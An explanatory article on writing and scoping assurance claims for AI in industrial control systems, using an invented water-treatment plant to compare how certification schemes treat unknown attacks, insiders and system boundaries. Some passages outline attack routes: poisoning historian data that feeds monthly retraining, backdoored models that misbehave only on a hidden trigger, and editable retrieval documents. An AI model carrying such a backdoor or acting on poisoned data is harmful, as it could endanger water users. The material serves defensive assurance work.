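# Unknown attacks, insider misuse and system boundaries: stating the limits of assurance claims for AI in industrial systems

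## Assurance claims for AI in industrial plants

An assurance claim is a statement, supported by argument and evidence, that a defined system has a defined property under stated conditions and for a stated period. Plant owners, regulators, insurers and customers usually see such claims in an assurance statement, which may be a certificate, an audit opinion, a safety case summary, a declaration of conformity or a test report. The assessor is the person or body that examines the evidence and issues or reviews the assurance statement.

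An assurance statement for a plant that uses artificial intelligence often says that it does not cover three things: attack routes that nobody has found yet, misuse by people with legitimate access, and failures that begin outside the system the assessor tested. These exclusions can be honest and still remove most of what a reader thought the statement promised. Judging how much they remove takes some knowledge of how plants run and what the AI does in them.

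### Where AI sits in a plant

Plants use operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes, as distinct from office IT. At the lowest level, sensors take measurements and actuators operate valves and pumps. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer, repeatedly reads the sensors, runs the same short program and drives the actuators. Supervisory systems, often called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), sit above the PLCs. They gather readings from many controllers, display them and let operators change settings. A data historian stores the readings over time.

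Engineers commonly classify this equipment with the Purdue Model, whose levels run from field devices at 0 to business networks at 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses the model to show where AI appears. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this voluntary guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies.

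| Purdue level | Equipment | AI uses in the CISA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1 | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state |
| 2 | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
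| 3 | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | Maintenance prediction; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Language models and AI agents for workflow; analysis of OT and IT data together, including threat detection |

Most AI at levels 0 to 3 is predictive machine learning. Large language models are mostly used at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data that the plant has exported.

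For assurance, though, the level matters less than what happens to the AI's output. Some systems only predict. In a fictional case from CISA, a model forecasts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the listed risk is that staff replace equipment too early. A missed failure would presumably cost more, but the generator would have failed without the model too. A claim about such a system can rest largely on its record of accuracy.

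Other systems recommend an action and an operator decides, so the assurance claim has to cover the operator as well. The guidance warns that people who rely on AI may miss safety-critical information whenever the AI misses it, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. An operator who has accepted every recommendation for six months has more or less handed over control, even if the system is still documented as advisory.

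In direct control, the AI's output moves the valve or pump without human intervention. CISA urges caution with these "active" systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and it advises plants to limit active control without a human in the loop. Where AI does update control logic, CISA suggests safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and defined points at which a person can intervene. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. An assurance claim about direct control has to be about the physical process itself, since a model can perform well on average and still cause damage during a short period of errors.

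### The example plant

Most of the examples from here on come from one drinking-water plant. The plant is invented, and so are its numbers.

The plant treats 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour. A machine-learning controller sets the chlorine dose, normally 1 milligram per litre (mg/L), and a PLC converts that dose into a speed for the dosing pump. Since 1 mg/L is 1 gram per cubic metre, the pump normally delivers 1 kilogram of chlorine an hour. The pump's mechanics stop it from delivering more than 3 kilograms an hour, whatever signal it receives. This limits the dose to 3 mg/L at normal flow, but the dose could reach 6 mg/L if the flow halved.

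A data historian records the readings. The vendor's cloud service uses those records to retrain the model once a month and sends the new version back to the plant. Twelve people have control access, meaning they can change the dose or the settings that govern it.

In the Purdue model, the sensors and pump sit at level 0, the PLC at level 1, the machine-learning controller at level 2 and the historian at level 3. The vendor's cloud is outside the plant. The plant uses AI for direct control, which is the use CISA is most wary of. In its guidance, CISA also prefers designs that push data out of the OT network without giving the AI system lasting access back in. The example plant can easily push its records out, but the retrained model has to come back in every month, and it then sets the dose.

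### The parts of a claim

The international vocabulary standard for this field, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships, energy installations and other industrial systems, uses the same definition (Hafver, 2025, *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*). Under this definition, assurance always concerns a particular claim, so calling a system "assured" is incomplete without stating the claim.

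The standard is also strict about what counts as a claim. It must be a true-or-false statement that a property stays within limits, with a limit on the uncertainty, for a set duration and under stated conditions. "The AI dosing system is safe and secure" fails this test, because no observation would clearly show it to be false. A claim that passes might have these parts:

| Part | In the example plant |
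|---|---|
| Property and its limits | The chlorine dose stays between 0.5 and 1.5 mg/L |
| System | The controller running one named version of the model, with the PLC and the dosing pump |
| Conditions | Flow is between 900 and 1,100 cubic metres an hour, and staff have calibrated the chlorine sensor within the past week |
| Uncertainty | The dose is within limits for at least 999 minutes in every 1,000, at 95% confidence |
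| Duration | Until the vendor's next model goes live, and for one month at most |

It is hard to set a duration for an assurance claim about AI. A one-year certificate for this plant would cover twelve different models, only one of which the assessor would have tested. DNV contrasts approvals that have a fixed validity, such as five years, with the continuous validation that AI-enabled systems need. In its March 2026 position paper, DNV argues more generally that one-time assurance is not enough, because models, data and operating conditions all change, and that evidence and risk assessments need regular updating for as long as the system runs (DNV, 2026). This seems right for the example plant, but it means that somebody has to produce fresh evidence every month or accept that the claim has lapsed.

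### Arguments and evidence

A claim needs evidence, and it needs an argument that explains why the evidence supports it. DNV's *AssuranceOps*, an article on keeping assurance up to date as AI systems change, gives a small example. An autonomous ship uses a vision model to spot obstacles. The claim is that the ship can navigate safely when visibility drops. The argument splits this in two: the vision model copes with reduced visibility, and the navigation system stays robust under those conditions. Test results, simulated scenarios, robustness checks and monitoring logs then serve as evidence for each half. (By the standard's own measure the fog claim still needs work, as it gives no figure for visibility and no duration.)

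The argument also rests on assumptions that nobody in the example has shown to be true, for instance that fog in the simulator resembles fog at sea. An assumption is a condition that must hold for the claim to be true and that some named person must maintain. ISO/IEC/IEEE draws a distinction from logic between valid and sound arguments. An argument is valid if true premises would guarantee its conclusion, and it is sound only if the premises are also true. An assessor can therefore write a valid argument that the water plant keeps its dose within limits, with "no authorised user tampers with the settings" among the premises. If an authorised user does tamper with them, the argument is still valid but no longer sound, so it no longer supports the claim.

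The companion standard on assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), likewise treats each item of evidence as having a scope of applicability, an uncertainty (including how credible its source is) and its own assumptions. A month of summer dosing records is good evidence about summer water, but it may not apply to a January flood. The recorded scope should state whether it does.

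Official guidance for AI in OT is still thin. CISA notes that international technical standards for AI mostly fit IT settings. DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), recommended practice DNV-RP-0671, sets out how to build and maintain the kind of case described above, but it leaves out organisations' management systems and work processes. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans a profile of its AI Risk Management Framework for critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced the profile in April 2026, but no draft appears to have followed by early December. A draft may carry a different name, because NIST has begun to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" in its communications under an executive order of September 2026.

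### Safety and security

Assurance statements often mention safety and security together, but the two words cover different properties. In CISA's usage, safety is physical and means that the OT system does not harm people or property. Security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems.

If a worn sensor at the water plant reads low and causes the controller to overdose the water, the plant has a safety failure with no attacker. A thief who copies the historian's records causes a security failure without affecting the water. If an intruder alters the sensor readings so that the controller overdoses, the plant has both failures at once. The evidence for safety also differs from the evidence for security. Engineers can use years of records to estimate how often a type of sensor wears out, and the rate will probably be similar next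 year. An intruder, however, chooses the method and timing of an attack, and may choose them because the tests did not cover them.

Separate safety and security reviews can each be accurate within their own scope and still pass a system with a serious weakness that falls outside both. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, describes how this happens with a robot. The penetration testers look for familiar software flaws but don't test the AI with subtly altered inputs. The safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable but doesn't consider that such inputs could cause a dangerous movement.

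### Three limits on the claim

An unknown attack path is a route to harm that the assessment did not identify. It may use a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that has no patch when someone first exploits it because those who could fix it don't know about it. It may also need no flaw, only a combination of ordinary features that nobody had considered together. Suppose staff can correct faulty readings in the plant's historian, and the vendor retrains the model on the historian's data. Anyone who gets into the historian can then alter that data and shift next month's chlorine dose without touching the controller. An assessor who tested only the controller's login and network connections would correctly report that both were secure, but would miss this path.

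**Authorised insiders.** An authorised insider is an employee, contractor or vendor engineer who misuses legitimate access deliberately, carelessly or under coercion. One of the twelve people with control access logs in on a night shift with their own password and raises the dose. The password check and the PLC both work correctly, because the plant gave this person the power to change the dose. Tests of the equipment therefore reveal little about the risk, which depends on who the twelve are, what each may do alone and who would notice. The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard's notes on the word "system" include personnel among the parts of a complete system. Leaving the twelve out of an assessment is therefore a choice about scope, and readers will not know about it unless it is in the assurance statement.

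The system boundary separates what the claim covers from what it treats as environment. Suppose the assessor draws it around the controller, the PLC and the pump. A mistake on the vendor's training server then mislabels a batch of records, and the new model doses too little chlorine. The water is under-treated even though everything inside the boundary works as tested. DNV wants assurance to start from a model of the entire AI-enabled system, including the people, equipment and surroundings that the AI interacts with, because some risks do not show up when assessors examine the AI component alone. This is a reason to draw a wide boundary, but each thing the assessor includes needs its own evidence, and the plant may have no right to inspect the vendor's servers.

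## Why certificates, audits and safety cases exclude these things

Assurance schemes differ in what they leave out. None of the schemes compared here covers undiscovered attack routes, though most do not state this. Their treatment of insiders varies. One widely used certification for network equipment assumes that administrators are honest, while nuclear security rules require plants to prepare for an employee who helps the attackers. Every scheme has a boundary, but only some name the party responsible for what is outside it. An assessor can therefore call the exclusion of unknown attacks standard practice, but has weak grounds for saying the same about insider misuse.

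None of these schemes was originally designed for AI. The example water plant could easily hold documents from three of them. Its router might have a certificate under Common Criteria, an international programme in which accredited laboratories test IT products against published security specifications. Its PLC might have one under IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The AI vendor might supply a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant working under American standards gives an opinion on a service company's controls. ISAE 3000 is the international standard for opinions of this kind. The comparison also includes IEC 61508, which covers equipment that performs safety functions, and the rules for protecting nuclear plants.

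### Attackers up to a stated strength

No laboratory can try every attack, so most security schemes state how capable an attacker the product should withstand. Under Common Criteria's evaluation method, ISO/IEC 18045, evaluators give a possible attack points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the design, access and equipment it requires. An attack that scores 9 or less needs only a "basic" attacker. The higher classes are enhanced-basic (10 to 13), moderate (14 to 19) and high (20 to 24).

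Suppose the plant's router has a flaw that an expert (6 points) could exploit after a month's work (4), with some restricted design documents (3), easy access (1) and ordinary equipment (0). The total is 14, so exploiting the flaw takes a moderate attacker. A laboratory testing against basic attackers could find this flaw, leave it in place and still pass the router. If a new tool later lets a proficient person (3) do the same work in a day (0), the total falls to 7 and a basic attacker can exploit the flaw, even though the router and its certificate are unchanged.

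This matters for ordinary plant equipment. ND iTC's *NDcPP v4.0* (2025), the current Common Criteria specification for network devices, calls for the lowest of five levels of vulnerability analysis, which means basic attackers. AI is one tool that could move the scores. Belliardi (2026), in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, lists AI-assisted attacks among the new challenges for industrial security. (Belliardi is secretary of the IEC committee responsible for these standards, but was giving a personal opinion.)

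IEC 62443 describes its attackers in words. Its security levels start at 0, which has no requirements:

| Security level | Attacker's means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse only | – | – | – |
| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

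A level 1 certificate does not cover deliberate attack. For that reason, ISCI's *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) recommends level 2 as the minimum. ISCI runs ISASecure, a certification programme based on these standards. A component also has a separate level for each of seven groups of requirements, such as user identification or restricted data flow, and each level describes only what the component can do. If the water plant buys a level 3 PLC and leaves its authentication switched off, the plant does not have level 3 protection.

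The claim attached to each security level may soon become weaker. Levels 2 to 4 now offer "protection against intentional violation" by the attacker described, according to the summary in PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)*. CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft amendment to the European version of the component standard, would instead have each level reduce the risk of misuse. It would also change the definition of a security level. ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an industry overview of the series, defines it as a measure of confidence in the system. The draft, reproduced in part in SIST's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), defines it as a set of measures that "supports a degree of risk reduction". CENELEC took comments until 5 June 2026, and the draft is not yet a standard. An evaluator can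 check that the measures exist but not that every attacker of a given strength would fail, so the new wording is easier to defend, though it gives a buyer less information.

Nuclear regulators also specify the attacker, in what they call the design basis threat. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines this as the attributes of the insiders and outside adversaries against whom a plant designs and evaluates its physical protection. Operators must defend against threats up to that level, and the state is responsible for anything beyond it. Most of its details are secret. A US rule from the 1960s, 10 CFR 50.13, does not require reactor owners to design against attacks by an enemy of the United States.

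It matters who decides which attacker a system is assessed against. A nuclear regulator tells the operator which attacker to defend against. A plant owner who follows IEC 62443 sets a target security level from the plant's own risk assessment, and a company applying for a Common Criteria certificate usually picks from a list of ready-made specifications.

None of this deals directly with undiscovered attack paths. For example, someone could edit records in the water plant's historian that are later used to retrain the model. This needs little skill and would probably score as a basic attack, but an evaluator who never considered the historian would still miss it. The claim "resists basic attackers" therefore means only that the evaluators found no way in for a basic attacker.

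### Administrators and other insiders

Common Criteria is at its bluntest here. ND iTC assumes that administrators "lack malicious intent" and does not expect the device to defend itself against one who sets out to compromise it. Because this is an assumption, the specification contains no requirements on the point. For a router that's reasonable. Somebody has to be able to reconfigure it, and the router can't tell a good reason from a bad one. (It can keep records, and the specification does require it to log administrators' logins and configuration changes.)

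The reasoning doesn't apply to a whole plant, where the operator can require a second signature or fit a limit that no administrator can change. If the water plant's assessor copies the assumption that administrators are honest from the router's certificate into a statement about the plant, the statement will exclude risks that the operator could have reduced.

IEC 62443 does include insiders. ISAGCA lists them among the threat actors, whether they act by accident or on purpose, and counts personnel as part of the control system. But the security levels fit insiders badly. In its requirements on the use of privileges, CENELEC describes attackers who circumvent the restrictions, but an operator who raises the chlorine dose on a night shift doesn't circumvent any. The control most likely to stop that operator is dual approval, where a second person has to confirm an action. CENELEC's example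 of when to use it is a change to a set point in a critical process, such as the chlorine dose. Yet the draft requires components to support dual approval only at level 4, so a level 3 PLC, designed to resist sophisticated outsiders, could still let one person with a password overdose the water.

Accountants exclude different things. SOC 2 examinations test access controls, so they partly cover an insider acting alone. ISAE 3000 has the practitioner describe any significant inherent limitations where appropriate, and the auditing literature routinely lists human error, collusion and management override as limitations of internal controls. Collusion and override are included because many controls consist of one person checking another. If the AI vendor requires a second engineer to approve each retrained model, the accountant can inspect a sample of last year's approvals, but the records will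 look correct even if the two engineers agreed to release a bad model or a manager ordered the second engineer to sign.

The first edition of IEC 61508, from 1998, left precautions against unauthorised people outside its scope. Since the second edition, in 2010, the hazard analysis has had to consider malevolent or unauthorised action where this is reasonably foreseeable. If it is, the standard recommends a security threat analysis and refers readers to IEC 62443 for guidance. An older safety case may therefore omit sabotage because nobody was required to consider it. Belliardi reports that a third edition is in progress and quotes the draft of a new introductory part of IEC 62443, according to which a control system "cannot be deemed to be safe if it is not also secure".

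Nuclear rules go furthest in addressing insiders. The long-standing US rule, 10 CFR 73.1, lists an internal threat separately and also assumes that outside attackers have a knowledgeable insider who may pass them information or join the assault. A 2025 executive order directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its reactor security rules, so anyone relying on the exact wording should check it. Because the whole nuclear industry has to assess insider misuse, assessors elsewhere can't claim that doing so is impossible, even though a waterworks lacks a nuclear plant's armed guards and budget.

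### Beyond the evaluated product

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration, and it can go out of date quickly. Between May and October 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which runs Canada's part of the programme, published four bulletins about flaws in the same certified build of Citrix NetScaler, an appliance that manages network traffic. In each bulletin, the Centre told users to install a newer build and added that the newer build had no Common Criteria certificate. Users therefore had to choose between a certified build with known flaws and an uncertified build that fixed them. ND iTC in effect assumes that they will install the newer build, since its specification relies on administrators to install updates regularly.

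AI makes this problem worse, because a flaw in a trained model may have no separate patch. As Belliardi points out, the fix may be to retrain the model on new data, which again leaves the user with a version the certificate doesn't cover.

ND iTC offers no assurance about traffic that only passes through an ordinary network device, and leaves that to additional specifications for products such as firewalls. The retrained model reaches the plant as this kind of traffic. The router's certificate therefore supports a claim about who can reconfigure the router, but not about the model file that will set next month's chlorine dose.

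Other schemes are clearer about who takes over at the boundary. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), the part of IEC 62443 that deals with whole systems, assumes that the plant already runs a security programme and manages its patches, and it names the parts of the series that cover both. The owner can look up those parts and check whether anyone is doing the work.

A company's SOC 2 report can leave out its suppliers' controls, which accountants call carving them out, but it has to identify the services concerned. It also lists the controls that customers need to operate for the company's own controls to work. The AI vendor's list might include control over who can edit the records a customer uploads. That would make the water plant responsible for the historian problem again, and the problem would go unaddressed if nobody at the plant read the list.

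### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Undiscovered attack paths | Authorised insiders | Failures outside the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria for network devices | Silent, beyond a search aimed at basic attackers | Excludes malicious administrators | Excludes other versions, physical attack and passing traffic |
| IEC 62443 | Silent; the levels describe attackers only | Includes them as a threat, but requires dual approval only at level 4 | Assumes the owner handles them and points to the relevant parts |
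| ISAE 3000 and SOC 2 | Exclude them in general terms, as an inherent limitation | Include lone insiders through access controls; exclude collusion and override | Include suppliers or carve them out, and identify which |
| IEC 61508 | Silent | Includes foreseeable malevolent action in the hazard analysis; leaves countermeasures to security standards | Requires a defined boundary and a list of outside events to consider |
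| Nuclear rules | Silent; operators defend up to the design basis threat | Include them | Include outside attackers up to that threat; the state takes the rest |

Most schemes in the table do not mention undiscovered paths, so an assessor who writes that exclusion down is being more open than most schemes are. Common practice does not support excluding insiders, however. The only outright exclusion in the insider column comes from a specification for a single type of device, where it is justified because the device cannot judge its administrator.

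### Four reasons for an exclusion

Exclusions made for different reasons can look the same, but a reader should respond to them differently. At least four reasons are common.

Assurance documents sometimes exclude a threat because no evidence could rule it out. However long the testers work, they can't show that the water plant has no undiscovered attack path. A useful report describes the search, as in "Two testers with full access to the controller and the historian spent ten days looking and found no way to change the dose." That gives readers evidence to weigh, whereas "Zero-day attacks are excluded" would be equally true if the testers had spent an afternoon.

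In other cases, something was left out because nobody paid for the work. The assessor could examine the vendor's training server, for example, given permission and a few more days. "Not examined, because the contract covered equipment at the plant only" is a clearer description of this gap than "Outside the scope of this assessment", which makes the exclusion sound unavoidable. With the clearer wording, readers can see that the gap can be closed and ask what that would cost.

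An assessor may also leave something out because it is another party's job. The exclusion then has to name the party and the duty, as in "The shift supervisor calibrates the chlorine sensor every week", so that it becomes an assumption somebody can check. The supervisor also has to be told, because otherwise the assessor has only shifted the blame.

The fourth reason is to limit liability. Such notices are common. IEC accepts no liability for damage from reliance on its standards, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security states that a Common Criteria certificate carries no warranty. A particularly clear example is on the second page of DNV's report on AI in the petroleum sector, *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, by Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024). Under the notice, unless DNV agrees otherwise in writing, "no third party may rely on" the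 report's contents and DNV owes third parties no duty of care. Norway's offshore safety regulator commissioned the report to increase knowledge about the risks of AI in the industry, so most of the people who could use it are third parties.

The notice is general enough to fit a report on another subject, and it gives those readers no reason to doubt any particular finding. A few pages later, Markussen and colleagues state a more useful limit. They explain that they concentrate on the safety of people and the environment, as the regulator's rules do, and that a report about operational reliability would have a different structure. A reader can act on that, for instance by not using the report to estimate lost production.

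Liability wording should be separate from the technical limits, because readers learn to skip both when they share a paragraph. The liability wording should state who may rely on the document and for what purpose.

A one-line exclusion can also cover several problems that were left out for different reasons. "Insider misuse is excluded" at the water plant might mean that nobody reviewed what the twelve people with control access can do, although the assessor could have done so in a day or two. It might mean that the employer does the vetting. Or it might mean that no review could rule out a conspiracy among all twelve. Only the conspiracy is impossible to rule out with evidence, and it is surely the least likely of these problems.

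### Flaws in certified products

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on how often certified products turn out to have flaws. The researchers collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates from the programme's official portal. Their software compared each product's vendor, name and version with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known flaws. Two of the researchers checked 100 matched certificates by hand and found that 89% of the software's matches were correct.

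The study found at least one known vulnerability for 88 of the active certificates and 274 of the archived ones, or about 7% of the total. That figure is hard to interpret because the software could match only 684 certificates to a product in the vulnerability database, and flaws can't be found this way in products that aren't listed. Among the matched certificates, a little over half have a vulnerability. This probably overstates the problem, since products are often listed because somebody has reported a flaw in them. The study also counts flaws in parts of a product that the laboratory never evaluated. Smartcards hardly appear, because that industry seldom reports its flaws through this database.

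About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the certification date, so the laboratories could not have looked them up. The other 41% were already public, but the laboratories did not necessarily miss them. The vendor may have fixed them in the certified version, and the public documents usually don't show whether it did.

For six of the nine evaluation requirements that Janovsky and colleagues analysed, products that had met a stricter version had less severe vulnerabilities on average, with correlations between -0.24 and -0.35. The researchers call this relationship strong, which seems an overstatement. Stricter evaluation had almost no link with the number of vulnerabilities. A demanding certificate is therefore some evidence that future flaws will be less severe, but almost no evidence that there will be fewer of them.

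One flaw can also affect many certificates. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a weakness in a software library on certified Infineon chips. It let attackers recover private encryption keys. The study's software linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 others that refer to those 16, typically because one certified product contains another.

These results from 2023 show that a certificate can be accurate on the day of issue and still cover a product with serious undiscovered flaws. They concern certified IT products in general and give no failure rate for PLCs, let alone machine-learning controllers.

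### The objection that exclusions hide the hardest risks

A critic could say that all this lets assessors off too lightly, because the statement leaves out the attacks most likely to poison the water, which are those that nobody foresaw and those by people with passwords. On this view, the assessor is paid for examining the easy part, and the plant gets a certificate to show its customers.

Janovsky and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that vendors narrow the evaluated part of a product to avoid scrutiny. In one example, the certification report for a network camera treats its local network as trusted, on the ground that attackers "have no chance to connect any malicious devices" to it. They also read 25 maintenance updates for products with newly reported flaws. These documents extend a certificate to a slightly changed product. Several described the flaw as out of scope and left the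 explanation to a report that the public can't see. The vendor also pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to accept a convenient boundary.

An assurance statement with no limits would be false. Twelve people have the power to try to overdose the water, and nobody knows every route into the controller, so no assessor can truthfully certify that an overdose will never happen. If regulators or customers insisted on such a promise, careful assessors would refuse to sign, and the plant would have to hire less careful ones.

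This reply is correct, but it only defends having some limits. It doesn't justify the exclusion in the camera's certificate, because the laboratory could have tested an attack from the local network but didn't have to, given the vendor's assumption. Of the four reasons for an exclusion, only the lack of any possible evidence makes the unlimited claim unprovable. The critic is right about exclusions made to save money until the statement makes clear that the work was possible, and about those left to another party until that party has accepted the job. The size of the exclusion also matters. A network camera's certificate can leave out theft of the camera and still be useful, but one that leaves out attacks over the network is of little use to a buyer worried about hackers.

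## Drawing the system boundary

An assessor can draw the system boundary around the equipment listed in the contract, or around everything that could cause the harm readers are worried about. The two boundaries may be nearly the same for an old-fashioned pump controller, but they are usually very different for an AI controller, because much of what determines its behaviour happens on computers owned by someone else.

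A procedure that starts from the harm has five steps:

1. State the physical harm that the claim is about.
2. Trace back from the harm to every signal, update, person and service that can influence it.
3. Place each item inside the boundary, outside it with an assumption, or outside it and unexamined.
4. Name an owner for each assumption.
5. Check the drawing against the plant as built.

### Working back from the harm

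The water plant has two harms to trace, too much chlorine and too little. They need separate traces because the pump's mechanics limit how much chlorine it can deliver, but nothing mechanical stops it from delivering none.

Both traces begin at the pump. The dose that reaches the water depends on the pump's speed, the strength of the chlorine solution and the flow of water. The PLC calculates the pump speed from the dose the controller requests and the reading on a flow meter, so the flow meter goes on the list even though it involves no AI. If the meter sticks at 1,000 cubic metres an hour while the real flow falls to 600, the pump keeps delivering 1 kilogram an hour and the dose rises to about 1.7 mg/L, above the 1.5 mg/L limit in the example claim, unless the controller detects the extra chlorine and requests less.

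The requested dose depends on the sensor readings, the controller's settings and the model. The model depends on the vendor's training server, the people who run it and the records from the plant's historian. Those records depend on the same sensors and on anyone who can edit them. A list of the equipment near the pump would miss the dependence on the historian.

An assessor tracing back from a possible harm could continue for years, because the vendor's server runs third-party software, probably in a data centre that another company owns. A reasonable rule is to stop at an item once something closer to the harm limits what the item can do, or once a named party has taken responsibility for it. An independent safeguard that neither the AI nor its users can change would make the trace much shorter. If the assessor runs out of time before reaching either stopping point, the last item stays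 on the drawing, marked as unexamined.

### Placing items and finding owners

An item belongs inside the boundary if the assessor has gathered evidence about it and the claim covers its failures. It belongs outside, covered by an assumption, if the claim depends on it, someone else looks after it, and the assumption is specific enough to check. Anything else that can influence the harm is outside and unexamined.

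A report can easily present an unexamined item as an assumption. For example, "The vendor's retraining process is secure" names nobody and gives no condition that anyone could check, so the retraining process is unexamined even if the report lists the sentence as an assumption.

The owner of a condition needs the power to keep it true, so the shift supervisor can own the weekly calibration of the chlorine sensor but not the safety of the vendor's server. IEC 62443 divides responsibility among the asset owner (here the waterworks), the product supplier, and the service providers who install and maintain the system. A supplement from December 2025, IEC PAS 62443-1-6, adds the cloud service provider. It gives guidance on internet-connected industrial devices while the committee revises the main standards. In the text that SIST reproduces, the supplement leaves the decision about acceptable risk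 with the asset owner in every case, including where another company runs the service. The waterworks can make the vendor responsible for checking training data, but it still has to decide whether to accept the risk that the vendor gets this wrong.

### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443-3-2, the part of the series on risk assessment, sets out the established way to draw a boundary in OT. The assessor first identifies the "system under consideration", which the 2020 text (previewed by SIST) defines as the collection of control-system assets needed for a "complete automation solution", including the relevant network equipment. The assessor then marks the system's perimeter and every access point, and makes an initial assessment of the risk.

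The next step divides the system into zones and conduits. A zone is a set of assets grouped by risk or by another criterion, such as function, location or the organisation responsible for them. A conduit is a group of communication channels that connect zones and share the same security requirements. Every asset has to belong to a zone or a conduit. Keeping control equipment apart from business systems has its own requirement in the standard. Others cover the separation of safety-related assets, wireless devices, temporarily connected devices such as a technician's laptop, and devices that connect through networks outside the system.

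If the initial risk is too high, the assessor examines each zone and conduit in detail and sets its target security level. The final documents include drawings of the zones and conduits and a list of assumptions about the operating environment. The asset owner has to approve the results.

At the water plant, the pump, PLC and sensors might form one zone, the controller and operator screens another, and the historian a third. The link that carries records to the vendor and brings the new model back would be a conduit to an outside zone. Mapping zones and conduits is useful because somebody has to account for every connection.

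Defining the system by what it needs has two weaknesses for AI. The assessor identifies the system before working out what could go wrong, and assessors can disagree about what it needs. The plant could dose water for weeks without the vendor's training server, so an assessor could follow the definition and leave the server out. Over a year, though, that server determines nearly every dose. An assessor who started from the possible harm would be less likely to miss it.

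The other weakness is that requirements for a conduit mostly concern the channel. The vendor's link can be encrypted, authenticated and closed to everyone else, and still deliver a model that underdoses the water.

Connected devices also make the zones harder to draw. According to SIST's text of the supplement, one device can now perform functions that used to belong to different zones, and a function once confined to one device can be spread over a network and the cloud. Under the supplement, asset owners should therefore define zones by function as well as by physical location. The supplement also describes the Purdue levels as a way to classify what equipment does, not as a security model. Drawing the boundary at the top of level 3 because the diagram has a line there does not show that influence stops at that line.

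### What AI adds to the drawing

Like AI systems, conventional control systems have suppliers and software updates, but AI adds items that can change a plant's behaviour without anyone editing a program or a setting. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reviews AI security in critical infrastructure. It defines the AI supply chain as everything needed to build, deploy and operate an AI system, from data sources and labelling to cloud providers and update channels.

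Errors in training data have a delayed effect. An error in the water plant's January records reaches the pump in February, when people may not connect the two. CISA advises operators to find out where training data is stored, keep it within the organisation's control, and manage who can view or change it. The water plant can do this for the data in its historian but not for the copy on the vendor's server, so the drawing shows them as separate items.

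The model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, usually come as a file. Whoever can replace the file can replace the controller's behaviour. A digital signature lets the plant confirm that the file came from the vendor and that nobody altered it on the way. But as Thapa and colleagues note, checks on origin and integrity don't prove that a model behaves safely. They also describe backdoors, where someone tampers with the training data so that the model misbehaves only under a particular trigger. If the trigger never comes up during testing, the model passes. The boundary drawing must therefore include the training data even when a claim covers only one version of the model, because the data shaped how that version behaves. Each retraining adds new data to check.

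Some language-model systems look up documents before they answer. These retrieval sources might be equipment manuals, old incident reports or supplier notices. Anyone who can edit a manual can change the advice that operators receive without changing the model or its version number. An assessor who tests such a system should record which documents it could retrieve and who may change them.

With cloud inference, the plant sends readings to a model on the provider's computers and receives a result. The provider can change the model without sending the plant anything, and the plant has no file to inspect. The connection delay also becomes part of the control system. Under the IEC supplement, the owner needs to secure the link, authenticate the service and establish that it performs as expected. CISA suggests asking whether the vendor's product can work on the premises or without a continuous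 connection, which would remove cloud inference from the system.

Vendors often want remote access to diagnose faults or tune the system. CISA advises routing any new vendor connection through the plant's existing gateway for outside access, under the plant's normal approval process. Some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. These AI features belong on the boundary drawing even if nobody has tested them, as do any unapproved AI tools that staff use.

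### Operating range and model version

A boundary that lists only equipment is incomplete, because the same equipment can be safe at one flow and dangerous at another. The example claim limits the flow to between 900 and 1,100 cubic metres an hour. If the training records contain almost no hours below 900, one can only guess how the model will behave at those flows, even if it performs well at 1,000.

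A limit on flow is much easier to enforce than one such as "water similar to the training data", because the plant measures flow. If the waterworks switches from a river to a reservoir, the chemistry changes even though the flow, equipment and model can stay the same. CISA calls the resulting loss of accuracy model drift, and lists changes to the production process among its causes. The operating range should therefore name the approved water source and use quantities that the plant measures, perhaps temperature and turbidity as well as flow. The drawing should also show what happens outside that range. CISA recommends a failsafe that returns the process to traditional automation or manual control, and this fallback also needs evidence or an owner.

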